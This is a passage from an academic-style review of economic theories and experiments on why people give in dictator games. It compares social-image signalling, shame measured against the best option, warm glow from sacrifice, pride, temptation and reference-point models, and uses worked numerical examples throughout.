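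Across both groups, the share choosing the imposed amount rose by more than chance would explain when p increased from 0 to 25 percent, and again when it increased from 25 to 50 percent. The increase to 75 percent made no clear difference. Equal splits clearly became less common when p rose to 25 percent, but the evidence for a further fall at 50 percent was weaker. Individual dictators also mostly behaved as predicted, with only 7 of the 59 ever changing their gift in a direction inconsistent with the model.

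The basic model predicts no cluster at zero when p is zero, but nearly a third of the first group kept everything in that case, even though the whole room would know. Andreoni and Bernheim can account for the cluster by assuming that some people don't care about fairness or don't care about their image. They also mention an earlier experiment by Bohnet and Frey in which dictators and recipients could identify each other and no dictator kept everything. Those participants all took the same course, and may have cared more about what the others in the room thought.

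### Image or a fixed norm

A fixed norm of equal division would explain much of this even without an audience. Suppose some dictators would feel very bad if they didn't split equally. They give half, and the others keep everything. If a small breach feels as bad as a large one, nobody gives slightly less than half. The choices made when p was zero therefore don't show whether people were following a rule or protecting their image. A theory of shame could also start from such a norm, perhaps deriving it as a bargaining solution.

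The choices at higher values of p are much harder to explain with a fixed norm alone. The dictators knew that their decisions counted, so a fixed norm gave them the same reason to split equally whatever p was. Yet equal splits fell by half as p rose in the group where chance could impose $1. Even if the norm feels less binding when chance makes unequal outcomes ordinary, someone who no longer feels obliged to share has no reason to give away a dollar, and almost half of that group gave exactly $1. They seem to have done so to make the low amount look like the result of chance. Only one dictator gave $1 when chance played no part, so seeing the amount in the instructions probably doesn't explain the choice.

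This is strong evidence that image matters, though it comes from only 59 dictators at one university. It does not show that image explains every equal split, since about a third of the second group still gave half at p = 75 percent, when a selfish choice was easiest to hide.

Later experiments with other designs suggest that private ideas of fairness account for a good deal of giving. Cappelen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2013), in *Face-saving or fair-minded*, had 200 students at the Norwegian School of Economics divide about $35, in sessions where not even the experimenters could link a choice to a person. They varied whether the recipient had a claim to the money, and whether the recipient got a letter explaining the dictator's choice or only the money with a note that it came from an economic experiment.

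When the recipient was a student who had done no work for the money, dictators gave away about 11 or 12 percent on average, with or without the explanation. When the recipient had done the same work as the dictator, they gave 21 percent without the explanation and 29 percent with it. When the recipient was a poor client of a microfinance lender in Tanzania, the figures were 43 and 60 percent. Having a good reason to share raised giving more than informing the recipient did. Informing the recipient mattered only when there was a good reason to share, and its combined effect in those two cases fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The pattern is consistent with a concern for image, since a dictator who thinks it fair to keep his own earnings has little to hide.

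When recipients had done the same work but would learn nothing about the split, 27 percent of dictators still divided the money equally. If dictators had only a smooth taste for fairness, none would divide it exactly equally without an audience. The 27 percent who did may have had a kinked preference, followed a rule or wanted to think well of themselves. An audience seems to increase the number of equal splits, but some people choose them without one, so Andreoni and Bernheim's explanation of the cluster at half is incomplete.

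*Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior* (Bašić and Verrina, 2020) reports four economic games in which people's own views of what is right helped to predict their choices. These views still helped when the researchers made social image more important, but what other people consider right became a better predictor than before.

Chance can also make people who have behaved well look selfish. In *Saving face*, a study of a trust game, chance sometimes replaced one player's decision with a payment of zero to the other. Many of the affected players gave up money to show that they had tried to pay more. A wish to correct a bad impression would explain this, but concern for their partners' earnings alone would not.

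### When half is not the obvious fair amount

The cost of an equal split seems to matter, as the model predicts. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, ran an online dictator game with 1,195 people and found that choices clustered more tightly around an equal split when the money was hypothetical. The pattern held in a second experiment with 308 people and larger stakes. Looking fair costs nothing when the money is hypothetical, but a fixed norm is also easier to obey then, so the result fits both explanations.

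In other experiments, some dictators gave more than half, which casts doubt on half as an upper limit. In *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* (2017), dictators agreed to let the experimenters put videos of their decisions on the internet. They gave a lot compared with dictators in other experiments, and a fair number gave everything, though others kept everything. Andreoni and Bernheim's model can't explain gifts of the whole amount if an equal split is the fairest outcome. Some of these dictators may have wanted to look generous rather than fair, which would fit Bénabou and Tirole's model better. In the Norwegian experiment, 27 percent of dictators gave everything to the Tanzanian client even when the client would learn nothing, so they may have thought the fair amount was more than half.

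Giving people the option to take money can also make equal splits less common. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) describes an experiment by List in which the dictator started with $10 and the recipient with $5. About 70 percent of dictators gave something, and gifts of $2.50, which left both with $7.50, were especially common. When dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, gifts of $2.50 were no longer especially common, although only 20 percent of dictators took the dollar.

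A fixed norm of equal division cannot explain why the cluster at half disappears when dictators can also take money. The image model can explain some of the change, because giving nothing looks better when taking is possible. But the effect may be small. In the 50-cent example, letting dictators take up to $10 would reduce the share giving half only from 72 to 67 percent. For the cluster to disappear in the model, people's idea of what is fair would probably also have to change with the options available.

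Andreoni and Bernheim allow the fairest division to differ from half, for instance when one person has earned the money. People then cluster at the new amount, provided that everyone agrees on it. Te Velde (2022) argues in *Heterogeneous norms* that existing image models fail when people disagree about what is right, because it is unclear which choice looks best. For example, a gift of 40 percent may look fair to people who think the dictator earned a larger share, but mean to others.

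## Shame measured against the best available option

*Ashamed to be selfish* (Dillenberger and Sadowski, 2012) gives each person her own norm and measures her shame against it, so disagreement about what is right is less of a problem. How the onlooker would rank the options makes no difference.

Dillenberger and Sadowski's *Ashamed to be Selfish* (2008), an earlier version of the article, gives the example of someone who crosses the road to avoid meeting a beggar. She would give him something if she walked past him. An altruist would have no reason to cross the road, and neither would someone who cared only about money, since she could walk past and give nothing.

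### Choosing the menu unseen

The person in the model first chooses a menu of allocations, where (6, 4) means $6 for her and $4 for a passive recipient. Nobody sees this choice. She then chooses one allocation from the menu, and the recipient sees both her choice and the alternatives. The pedestrian chooses a menu when she chooses a side of the road. On the far side she can only keep her money, while on the near side she can also give some of it away.

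Dillenberger and Sadowski assume that people can feel ashamed when someone sees their selfish choice, even if that person doesn't know who made it, so their model can apply to anonymous dictator games.

The value of a menu A to her is

U(A) = the highest value, over all options a in A, of u(a) − g(a, M).

Here u(a) is the private value of a, or what it would be worth to her if it were the only option. φ(a) is the option's score under the norm, and M is the highest score on the menu. The last term, g, is shame. It is zero if a has the highest score and positive if a scores lower, and it never falls when M rises. She therefore weighs what she wants against how far she would visibly fall short of the highest-scoring option.

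Dillenberger and Sadowski illustrate the formula with a person who divides $10, in whole dollars, between herself and a recipient. The private value of a division is twice the money she keeps, and its norm score is her payoff multiplied by the recipient's. Shame is the amount by which that score falls short of the highest possible score, which is 25 for an equal split.

| Division | Private value | Norm score | Shame | Private value minus shame |
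| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 0) | 20 | 0 | 25 | −5 |
| (9, 1) | 18 | 9 | 16 | 2 |
| (8, 2) | 16 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| (7, 3) | 14 | 21 | 4 | 10 |
| (6, 4) | 12 | 24 | 1 | 11 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 25 | 0 | 10 |

She chooses (6, 4), so the game is worth 11 to her. If she can instead leave with $9 and the recipient gets nothing, she gets a private value of 18 and feels no shame, because (9, 0) is the only option on that menu. She leaves, as about a third of the participants did in the exit experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes that inspired the model. She would leave for any payment above $5.50. Yet she could have stayed and chosen (9, 1), which gives her the same $9 and the recipient a dollar more. She doesn't mind the recipient having that dollar, but she wants to avoid choosing (9, 1) when she could have chosen (5, 5).

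### What the axioms rule out

The formula contains three functions that nobody can observe. Dillenberger and Sadowski justify it by stating conditions, or axioms, on her ranking of menus and her norm, and proving that anyone who satisfies them behaves as if she used the formula. Below, A ≽ B means she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, A ≻ B means she strictly prefers A, and A ∪ B is the menu that contains everything in either.

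Left betweenness requires that if A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B. In the standard theory, extra options never hurt because the chooser can ignore them. Here, combining two menus can hurt her, and it never leaves her better off than the better menu alone. In the $10 example, the menu {(10, 1)} is worth 20 and {(4, 3)} is worth 8. Together they are worth 18, because she still chooses (10, 1), but its score is now 2 below the 12 that (4, 3) would score. The axiom excludes people who enjoy a gift more when they could have refused to make it, since they would prefer a menu with both giving and keeping to either option alone.

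The full version of the axiom also requires that if A ≻ B, and adding B would make some larger menu containing A worse, then adding B makes A worse. If an option shames her when she has many alternatives, it must also shame her when she has fewer.

Under a further axiom, if adding an option b makes a menu worse for a person, her norm must rank b above everything already on the menu. We can therefore infer her norm from the options she wants removed. The axiom excludes temptation, where the option she wants removed is one she thinks she should not choose.

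The other conditions on the norm are easier to accept for some purposes than for others:

- **Ranking.** The norm is a single ranking of allocations that stays the same on every menu. Sen's guest, whose manners forbid taking an apple only when it is the last one, has no such norm. Together with the previous axiom, this means that only the best option by the norm causes shame, so adding a second-best option makes no difference.
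- **Pareto.** If a gives both people at least as much as b, and at least one of them more, the norm ranks a above b, provided that b gives each of them something. This excludes anyone who thinks it right to waste money for the sake of equality.
- **Compensation.** A large enough gain for one person can make up for a loss to the other. For some x, the norm ranks (x, 1) level with (10, 10), and in the $10 example x is 100. This excludes a norm that always puts the worse-off person first, because then no sum would be enough.

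The Pareto axiom implies that (1,000,000, 6) is a fairer allocation than (5, 5), which many people would deny. Dillenberger and Sadowski reply that these people are imagining the million could be shared. If it could, the menu would include a third, fairer allocation, and choosing (1,000,000, 6) would be shameful by comparison. This is a reasonable answer for menus with only two options, though people may not drop a rule about equality just because an experimenter has made it expensive to follow.

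The last axiom is selfishness. In the 2008 version, she prefers the one-option menu {a} to {b} exactly when a gives her more money than b. She has nothing to be ashamed of when there is only one option, so her ranking of these menus shows what she wants in private. The axiom excludes altruists, who would strictly prefer {(9, 1)} to {(9, 0)}, and spiteful people, who would have the opposite preference. It also excludes people who give partly from altruism and partly from shame, who are probably common. The published article uses a less strict version.

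### From the axioms to the norm

The working paper develops the theory in three theorems. The first applies to anyone who would be shamed by at least one extra option, and shows that she satisfies the axioms if and only if the general formula describes her ranking of menus. Its only restrictions on shame are that shame appears when she falls short of the best option and does not shrink as that option improves.

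The second theorem adds an axiom called Consistency, which holds exactly when one fixed ranking of allocations explains her choices from every menu. Shame in proportion to the shortfall, as in the $10 example, has this property. The formula is then

U(A) = the highest value of [u(a) + βφ(a)] − βM,

where β is the weight she puts on the norm, and the highest value is again over all options in A. Since βM is the same whichever option she chooses, she always chooses the option with the highest u(a) + βφ(a). In the $10 example β is 1, so she acts as if she wanted to maximise twice her own payoff plus the product of the two payoffs.

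Anyone who saw only her choice of (6, 4) could take her for an altruist with exactly those preferences. A real altruist of that kind would value the game at 36 and the $9 exit at 18, so would stay. Dillenberger and Sadowski conclude that shame can be mistaken for altruism only when choices from menus follow a fixed ranking. A reversal like the graduate's would reveal shame even if nobody saw how she chose her menus.

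The product comes from the third theorem. Suppose that how much raising one person's payoff contributes to fairness doesn't depend on how much the other person has. Dillenberger and Sadowski defend this assumption by arguing that no one can compare different people's utilities. They prove that the norm score can then take the form v₁(a₁)v₂(a₂), where v₁ and v₂ are utility functions for her money and the recipient's. The fairest option has the largest product.

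This is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed as the agreement two people should reach if each gets nothing without one. In the model, she judges the menu by what she and the recipient would agree on if they bargained, although they never do.

Both utility functions reflect her own view, which may be wrong about the recipient. They also need not favour an equal split. If v₁ is the square root of her money and v₂ is the recipient's money, their product is largest when she gives away two-thirds of the total. Unlike a norm fixed at half, a norm of this kind could explain why some people in the Norwegian experiment gave more than half to a poor stranger.

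### Whether a larger gift causes a reversal

The graduate sent $10 when the letter asked only for that, and nothing when it also suggested $100. Suppose her norm scores no gift (n) at 0, the small gift (s) at 1 and the large gift (l) at 9, and their private costs are 0, 0.5 and 4. She chooses the option with the lowest total of cost and shame, so with these numbers her choice depends on how shame grows with the shortfall from the best available score.

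If shame is proportional to the shortfall, no reversal can occur. Adding the large gift raises the highest score from 1 to 9, which adds the same 8 points of shortfall to refusing and to the small gift. If she preferred the small gift to refusing before, she still does. She may switch to the large gift, as she does with these numbers, but she cannot switch to refusing, which is what the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) requires.

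Now let shame be the square root of the shortfall. When only the small gift is available, refusing brings shame of 1 and giving costs 0.5, so she gives. When the large gift is also available, refusing brings shame of 3. Giving the small gift brings shame of √8, or about 2.83, and its cost of 0.5 raises the total to 3.33. The large gift costs 4, so she refuses because that has the lowest total.

The small gift removes all her shame when it is the best option available. When the large gift is also available, the small one removes only a sixth of a point, less than it costs her, because a little more generosity hardly reduces her shame when she is far below the best option. Squared shame has the opposite effect, because it grows faster the further she falls short. If shame is 0.04 times the square of the shortfall, she refuses when only the small gift is available, but makes the small gift when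 the large one is also available.

| Shame from a shortfall of d | Totals for n, s | Choice from {n, s} | Totals for n, s, l | Choice from {n, s, l} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d | 1, 0.5 | s | 9, 8.5, 4 | l |
| √d | 1, 0.5 | s | 3, 3.33, 4 | n |
| 0.04d² | 0.04, 0.5 | n | 3.24, 3.06, 4 | s |

With square-root shame, the large gift would have this effect even with a score of 1.6 instead of 9, as long as it cost more than the shame of refusing it. If it cost less, she might give it. The general formula allows all three shapes of shame, so the theory permits the graduate's reversal but does not predict it. Hashidate and Yoshihara use the same kind of standard in a model of random choice, but get the push towards the compromise instead.

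The curvature of shame depends on the scores 0, 1 and 9, which are partly a convention. In the general theorem the norm only ranks the options, so we could replace the scores with their square roots, 0, 1 and 3. If shame were proportional to the shortfall on that scale, a reversal would again be impossible. More generally, a reversal is impossible whenever shame equals a quantity that depends only on the best option minus one that depends only on the chosen option. On any scale, what matters is whether the small gift relieves less shame when a better gift is available.

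The Nash norm can produce this pattern in the $10 game. Suppose shame is the square root of the shortfall in the product, and each dollar given away still costs her 2. If she can choose only between (10, 0) and (9, 1), keeping everything brings shame of 3 and giving a dollar costs 2, so she gives the dollar. If (5, 5) is also available, keeping everything brings shame of 5, giving a dollar costs 2 and brings shame of 4, for a total of 6, and an equal split costs 10, so she keeps everything.

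The same kind of shame would also produce equal splits. When she can divide $10 as she likes, the product falls short of 25 by the square of the number of dollars she keeps beyond five. The square root of that shortfall is the number of extra dollars, so shame has a sharp point at exactly half. If we multiply her shame by a constant k, she splits equally when k is above 2 and keeps everything when k is below 2. This roughly matches the two clusters that Andreoni and Bernheim found when chance played no part. The explanation doesn't need an audience that draws inferences, but it requires shame to have a particular shape.

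The reversal can also arise if shame is proportional to the shortfall on each menu but has a smaller weight on menus where the best option is very demanding, as it might for someone who takes a norm less seriously the more demanding it is. Suppose the weight is 1 when the best score is 1, and 0.4 when the best score is 9. The totals for the longer letter are then 3.6 for nothing, 3.7 for the small gift and 4 for the large one, so the graduate refuses.

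### Why the independence axiom matters

Ridout mistakenly describes the 2012 model as using "an EU setting" (expected utility, the standard theory of choice between lotteries). The allocations in the published model are sure sums of money, and Dillenberger and Sadowski reject the independence axiom that expected utility depends on.

Applied to menus, the independence axiom says that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and some third menu C to a coin toss between B and C. This axiom would have made the reversal impossible, as Gul and Pesendorfer in effect showed in 2001 in a theory of temptation with almost the same mathematics. They assumed independence and three other axioms, and derived a cost of self-control equal to the gap in temptation between the most tempting option and the chosen one, which is proportional shame with temptation in place of the norm. Choices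 in their theory follow a fixed ranking, so they satisfy WARP.

*Uphill self-control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2010) keeps Gul and Pesendorfer's other axioms but weakens independence, so the cost of self-control can rise faster than the gap. Its example is a dieter who skips dessert when the alternative is a small one, but takes the small dessert when a large one is also available. Her choices match those of the donor with squared shame. We want to explain the opposite reversal, which requires a cost that rises more slowly than the gap. A theory that assumed independence would rule out both reversals.

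Independence is also a doubtful condition on norms. If the norm score is the product of the payoffs, (10, 0) and (0, 10) both score zero. Many people would think it fairer to toss a coin for the $10 than to give it to either person outright, but under independence the coin toss would also score zero.

*Menu-Dependent Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2015) makes the cost of resisting temptation proportional to the gap, but the weight on the gap increases with the strongest temptation on the menu. The idea is that seeing a large cake brings on a craving that weakens the dieter's resolve. This increasing weight can move the dieter to the compromise, but it cannot produce the graduate's reversal, which needs a weight that decreases as the best option becomes more demanding.

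### An onlooker who infers nothing

In this model, the recipient only has to see the giver's choice and the menu of options, whereas in the signalling account someone has to infer what sort of person sends $10. The generosity of the rest of the population therefore doesn't affect what the giver does. If everyone else in an office starts giving to a collection, the last colleague feels no more shame than before, unless their gifts change her norm or her menu.

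The two accounts also disagree about the effect of offering a very large gift that nobody makes. It has no effect in the signalling model, but it increases shame in this one because it raises the best available score, whether or not anyone would choose it. An experimenter could add a gift that people can afford but almost never make, and see whether more of them refuse the small one. A rise in refusals would favour the shame model. No change would be evidence against shame that flattens out, but not against proportional shame.

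The shame model is harder to reconcile with the dictators who gave exactly $1 in Andreoni and Bernheim's experiment, apparently so that recipients might attribute the gift to chance. In Dillenberger and Sadowski's model, the recipient always sees the choice, so the dictator cannot pass it off as chance. We could assume that shame is weaker when the recipient is less sure that the dictator made the decision. But the dictator would then care about what the recipient infers from a gift of $1, and the model would lose the feature that most distinguishes it from signalling.

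List's experiment on taking raises a different problem. A dictator who took the dollar ended up with $11 and left the recipient with $4. Under the Nash norm with utility equal to money, that allocation scores 44, below the 56.25 of an even split at $7.50 each. Adding the option to take therefore doesn't change the best score on the menu or the shame attached to any old option, so the model implies that everyone who doesn't take the dollar should give what they would have given before. Only 20 percent of dictators took it. If they would otherwise have given nothing, the average offer should have fallen by about 20 cents, but Noor and Takeoka report that it fell from $1 to zero.

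The chance to take money may well change what people think is right, so that keeping their own $10 seems decent enough. A defender of the shame model could offer this explanation, but a norm that changes with the menu violates the ranking axiom. Noor and Takeoka suggest instead that people want to share but are tempted to be selfish, and that the option of taking strengthens the temptation.

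## Telling altruism, pride, shame and temptation apart by the menus people choose

Someone who shares money with a stranger in front of witnesses may care about the stranger or only dread looking mean. She may enjoy the sacrifice or have to fight an urge to keep everything. Witnesses see the same gift in every case. Dillenberger and Sadowski looked for shame in an earlier stage, when a person privately picks the menu she will later choose from. Later theorists kept both stages and used them to separate shame from the other motives.

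### Four people who make the same gift

Suppose a person can keep $10 (k), or keep $6 and give a recipient $4 (s). She first chooses one of the menus {k}, {s} and {k, s} in private, then chooses from that menu while the recipient watches. Four people could all choose s from {k, s} and still rank the menus differently.

An altruist wants the recipient to have the $4. Adding s to {k} makes the menu better for her, because now she can share. Adding k to {s} makes no difference, since she would never choose k.

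A proud person enjoys being seen to give up money for someone else. She gets no such pleasure from {s}, which leaves her no choice. She therefore prefers {s, k} to {s}, even though she will turn k down.

For a person prone to shame, by contrast, adding s to {k} makes the menu worse, because she must then either share or look selfish. Adding k to {s} makes no difference if her shame is strong enough that she shares anyway.

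The fourth person sincerely wants to share but finds $10 hard to resist when it is in front of her. She would rather have {s} than {k, s}, much as a dieter might prefer a restaurant that serves no dessert.

Of these four, only the ashamed person wants to remove the generous option from the menu. Adding the selfish option hurts the tempted person, pleases the proud one and leaves the altruist indifferent.

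### A separate weight for each motive

Saito (2015), in *Impure Altruism and Impure Selfishness*, puts all four motives into one formula. In a simple version with one recipient and utility equal to money, a menu is worth the highest value, over the options on it, of

αx + y + πα(X − x) − σ(Y − y).

Here x is what she keeps and y is what the recipient gets. The most she could have kept is X, and the most the recipient could have got is Y. The weight α measures how much she values her own money compared with the recipient's, so a small α means strong altruism. If π is positive, she takes pride in each dollar she gives up. If it is negative, each of those dollars is a temptation she finds unpleasant to resist. Finally, σ is her shame for each dollar the recipient could have got but didn't.

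These numbers produce the four people above:

| Motive | α | π | σ | Value of {k} | Value of {s} | Value of {k, s} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruism | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Pride | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 20.8 |
| Shame | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Temptation | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Once she has a menu, she chooses the option with the highest (1 − π)αx + (1 + σ)y. For both the proud person and the ashamed one, a dollar of her own therefore counts for 80 percent as much as a dollar for the recipient. They and a pure altruist with an α of 0.8 would make the same choice from every menu, so a researcher could not tell the three apart by watching them divide money.

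Their private choices of menus reveal the weights one at a time. One-option menus come first, because pride, shame and temptation don't affect the choice between them. The ashamed person is indifferent between a menu that offers only $10 for herself and one that offers only $6 for herself and $8 for the recipient. She values $4 for herself as much as $8 for the recipient, so α is 2.

We find π by adding a selfish option that the person will turn down. The proud person likes {k, s} as much as a menu whose only option is to keep $8.40 and give $4. The unused chance to keep everything is therefore worth $2.40 to her, which is 0.6 of the $4 she gives up, so her π is 0.6. The tempted person would pay $2 to have the same option removed, so her π is −0.5.

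To find σ, we add a generous option that the ashamed person will turn down. Suppose she can keep $10, and we add the option of keeping $4 and giving $4. She still keeps the $10, but the menu is now worth the same to her as a menu offering only $7. If α is 2, the lost $3 is worth 6 units of value. She withheld $4, so σ is 6/4, or 1.5.

The researcher has to know which option the decision maker will turn down, and Saito infers that from her choice of menus too. If adding an option makes her like a menu more, she may intend to choose that option, or she may look forward to rejecting it. But her pride depends only on the most selfish option available. If the menu already contains something more selfish than the new option, rejecting the new one can't add to her pride, so she must intend to choose it.

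Saito gets such exact weights by assuming the independence axiom, which makes each feeling proportional to the money involved. But public choices in the model then obey WARP, so it can't produce the graduate's reversal. Pride and temptation also share a single weight, π. The model can't distinguish someone who feels both equally strongly from someone who feels neither, because π is zero in both cases.

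Some evidence suggests that temptation belongs in the model. Saito cites an experiment by Noor and Ren in which dictators gave away 65 percent of the money on average when payment would come a month later, and 38 percent when it would be immediate. Unlike the presence of an audience, the temptation of immediate money can explain this difference.

The model also predicts, unexpectedly, that moderate givers are the ones who take an exit option. Suppose people can quietly leave with $9 or stay and divide $10. Everyone values money at its square root, has a σ of 1 and feels no pride or temptation, but α varies from person to person. Those who would have given between about 13 cents and $5.70 leave. The most generous stay because they want to give, and the stingiest stay because the extra dollar is worth more to them than avoiding the shame. Saito points to two laboratory experiments in which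 medium-sized donors were the most likely to leave, though the prediction depends on assuming that selfish people feel shame about as strongly as others do.

### Valuing the chance to be selfish

Evren and Minardi (2011), in *Warm-Glow Giving and Freedom to be Selfish*, whose final version appeared in 2017, build a whole theory on the proud person's preference. They start from the observation that people value a generous act only when they do it freely. A menu is worth the highest value of

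U(x, y, X − x),

where the last term is again the money she gives up by not choosing the most selfish option. U never falls when that term rises. Evren and Minardi call the resulting satisfaction warm glow, and they leave open whether anyone has to be watching. They count only efficient options, meaning those that no other option beats for one person without costing somebody else, so nobody gets a glow from burning money.

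Andreoni's model is a special case of Evren and Minardi's theory, because the money a donor could have kept is her gift. Andreoni's formula alone doesn't determine how she would feel about a gift she had to make, but in Evren and Minardi's theory she gets no warm glow from it.

Evren and Minardi's theory directly contradicts the shame model. They assume that when all the options are efficient, a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains. The ashamed person in the table breaks this rule, because {k, s} is worth 16 to her and {k} is worth 20. The proud person breaks Dillenberger and Sadowski's rule that a combined menu is never better than the better of its parts, because {k, s} is worth more to her than either option alone. Someone who obeyed both rules would value a combined menu exactly as much as its better part, as an ordinary altruist or egoist does, and so would show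 neither pride nor shame.

The two models also differ on which acts deserve credit. In the shame model, a person's norm takes her own payoff into account, so she may decide that a burdensome act that helps hardly anyone is not worth doing. For example, she might stay home from a large election without shame, because voting takes time and almost never changes the result. In Evren and Minardi's model, a voter gets a warm glow from the sacrifice itself.

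Oddly, this focus on sacrifice implies that someone can do less good and feel at least as pleased with herself. Suppose she splits $10 equally when she could have kept it all. She gives up $5, and the recipient gains $5. If the selfish alternative instead gave her $11 and the recipient $4, the same split would benefit the recipient by only $1, but she would give up $6, so the theory implies that she would be at least as pleased. Evren and Minardi acknowledge that this kind of warm glow is egoistic.

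Their theory allows violations of WARP, but not the graduate's choice reversal, because only a new selfish option can change how she ranks the old ones. Refusing to give is the most selfish option in both letters, so adding the $100 gift leaves the glow from the $10 gift unchanged. If she preferred giving $10 to giving nothing before, she still does.

That makes the theory a good candidate for explaining List's experiment on taking, which was a problem for the shame model. Suppose a dictator with $10 gets a glow worth 2√d dollars from giving up d dollars. If she can only give, she does best to give $1, which brings a glow worth $2. If she can also take $1 from the recipient, leaving the recipient's money alone counts as giving up a dollar and already brings the $2 glow. Giving a dollar as well would add only 83 cents of glow, so she gives nothing. The median offer in List's experiment fell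 in the same way, from $1 to zero. But this explanation works only if the glow grows more slowly as the sacrifice gets larger. If pride were proportional to the sacrifice, as in Saito's model, the option to take would not change her gift.

The disagreement also matters for policy, because a government that knows only that all four people have been sharing can't tell whom a policy would help. If the state takes $4 from everyone and gives it to the recipients, {s} replaces {k, s}. In the table, the altruist is indifferent, the proud person loses 4.8 and the tempted person gains 1. If the state bans anyone from asking for the money, {k} replaces {k, s}. The ashamed person then gains 4 and the other three lose.

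Fines have a similar hidden effect, a point Evren and Minardi raise about fines for not voting. Suppose keeping everything now carries a $3 fine. The proud person in the table still shares and so never pays it, but the menu's value to her falls from 20.8 to 17.2 because sharing now means giving up only $1 instead of $4. The loss of pride also cancels 60 percent of the fine's effect on her incentive to share.

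People also choose menus outside the laboratory, for example when they save. Evren and Minardi consider parents who will later divide their savings and a state pension between themselves and an heir, who pays for the pension through a tax. Suppose the pension shrinks by 20 cents for each extra dollar the parents save. Altruistic parents value that dollar in full, because the heir can get 80 cents more as a bequest and pays 20 cents less in tax. Parents who care only about the size of their own gift count just the 80 cents, so they save less. If both kinds of parents had the same savings, they could leave identical bequests, so an observer could distinguish them only by how much they had chosen to save.

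### A reference point that moves with the menu

All of these models compare the person's choice with a fixed kind of option. Dillenberger and Sadowski use the best option by her norm, Evren and Minardi use the most selfish one, and Saito uses both extremes. Hashidate (2018) aims to cover all three with one model in *Social Image Concern and Reference Point Formation*, a discussion paper that became an article in 2021. The model adds a step between choosing a menu and choosing from it, in which the person privately forms a reference point that depends on what the menu contains.

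The dictator's reference point need not be an option on her menu. Hashidate considers a menu on which she either keeps a dollar or gives it to the other person. If her reference point has to be on the menu, it is one of those two outcomes. She should then feel no shame in keeping the dollar when society considers that acceptable, and no pride in giving it away when society expects that. But she may have absorbed a simple maxim such as "selfishness is bad", and feel shame or pride anyway. A reference point of 50 cents each, for instance, would let her feel ashamed of keeping the dollar and proud of giving it, even though she can't split it.

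Hashidate limits this freedom with a condition on how menus combine. If every option on one menu gives her at least as much money as every option on another, the combined menu must rank between the two when judged by her own payoff alone. The same must hold when she judges by what others receive. He also relaxes independence, so an option she doesn't choose can change what she does choose. The same person can therefore feel proud on one menu and tempted on another, and the model also allows other feelings, such as spite. This is probably more realistic than a single fixed standard, but a model that allows so much rules out less. To test it, a researcher would need some independent idea of where the reference point lies.

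### What people admire and what they usually do

Saruya and Yagasaki (2025), in *Norms and Emotions*, offer one. In their model the reference point is the option on the menu that the person thinks other people most commonly choose. She then compares her own choice with it by how admirable she thinks each one is. She feels pride if she does better than the usual choice and shame if she does worse. The value of choosing option a is

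u(a) − [shortfall in admiration] + β × [excess in admiration],

where u(a) is its private value. At most one of the two terms in brackets is above zero. If β is below 1, shame moves her more than pride does.

Suppose a collector may come to her door. Refusing has a private value of 6 and giving has a private value of 0. She scores giving at 10 for admirability and refusing at 0, and her β is 0.5. Her behaviour depends on what she thinks her neighbours do:

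| Usual choice, and admirability of giving | Value of refusing | Value of giving | At the door | If she can avoid the collector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbours refuse, 10 | 6 | 5 | refuses | indifferent |
| Neighbours give, 10 | −4 | 0 | gives | avoids |
| Neighbours refuse, 14 | 6 | 7 | gives | stays in |

A charity could get a potential donor to give either by persuading her that her neighbours give or by making her admire giving more. Both methods work if she is already at the door. If she knows in advance that the charity is coming, the first method leads her to go out, while the second makes her glad to answer the door. Saruya and Yagasaki cite a laboratory experiment by Klinowski that fits the prediction for the first method. People who learned about another person's large donation after agreeing to take part gave more, but when people learned about it beforehand, fewer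 took part.

The table may also explain why, in the research that Saruya and Yagasaki review, appeals tend to work better when what people admire matches what they commonly do. Refusing brings her 10 in shame when people admire giving and also do it, whereas giving brings her only 5 in pride when they admire it but rarely do it.

We can infer from the menus a person prefers both what she thinks most people do and what she admires. If she would rather choose between $0 and $10 than have to give $10, and she gives $10 in either case, then $0 must be her reference point, so she thinks most people refuse. If she would rather have no choice but to give nothing than choose between $0 and $10, then she must admire the $10 gift more. In Evren and Minardi's theory, by contrast, any selfish option can make giving more satisfying, however few people would choose it. A researcher could test between the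 two theories by telling some subjects that almost nobody keeps everything. Inferring norms from menus fails if she thinks people always do what they admire, because her menu choices then look the same as they would if common practice didn't matter to her.

In Saruya and Yagasaki's model, as in the signalling account, a donor's choice depends on what other people do, but only through her beliefs about their behaviour. Those beliefs don't have to be correct, which makes the model easier to apply to one person, but it doesn't explain where they come from.

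The model allows some violations of WARP. In one example, a donor thinks that most people give nothing if they can, and that those who have to give usually give $100. When she can give only $10 or $100, she gives $100 to avoid shame. When she can also give $0, she gives $10, because a small gift is now enough to make her proud.

The graduate's reversal is harder to explain. Suppose she thinks most people refuse when they get the short letter but give $100 when they get the long one. Her $10 gift then earns her pride with the short letter but only reduces her shame with the long one. If shame moves her more than pride, the gift is worth even more to her, compared with refusing, when she gets the long letter, so she has no reason to stop giving. She can switch to refusing only if pride moves her more than shame.

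For example, suppose the admiration scores of $0, $10 and $100 are 0, 1 and 9, the private costs of the two gifts are 1.5 and 12, and β is 2. With the short letter, giving $10 brings 2 in pride and costs 1.5, so the donor gives. With the long letter, refusing is worth −9, giving $10 is worth −9.5 and giving $100 is worth −12, so the donor refuses. But Saruya and Yagasaki cite evidence from Butera and colleagues that shame is stronger than pride. If that holds for most donors, this model can't explain the reversal for most of them.

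### Asking people to choose menus

In *Impure motivations in social preferences*, Hashidate, Kawamura and colleagues (2024) tried the method directly in France and Japan. Participants chose between menus of allocations, each dividing gains between themselves and another participant. The researchers also varied how public the later choice from the menu would be, to see how much social image and self-image mattered. In their account, negative feelings such as guilt make people prefer smaller menus, while positive ones such as pride make them prefer larger menus. Such feelings had an important effect on menu choices in both countries, and the negative ones seemed stronger.

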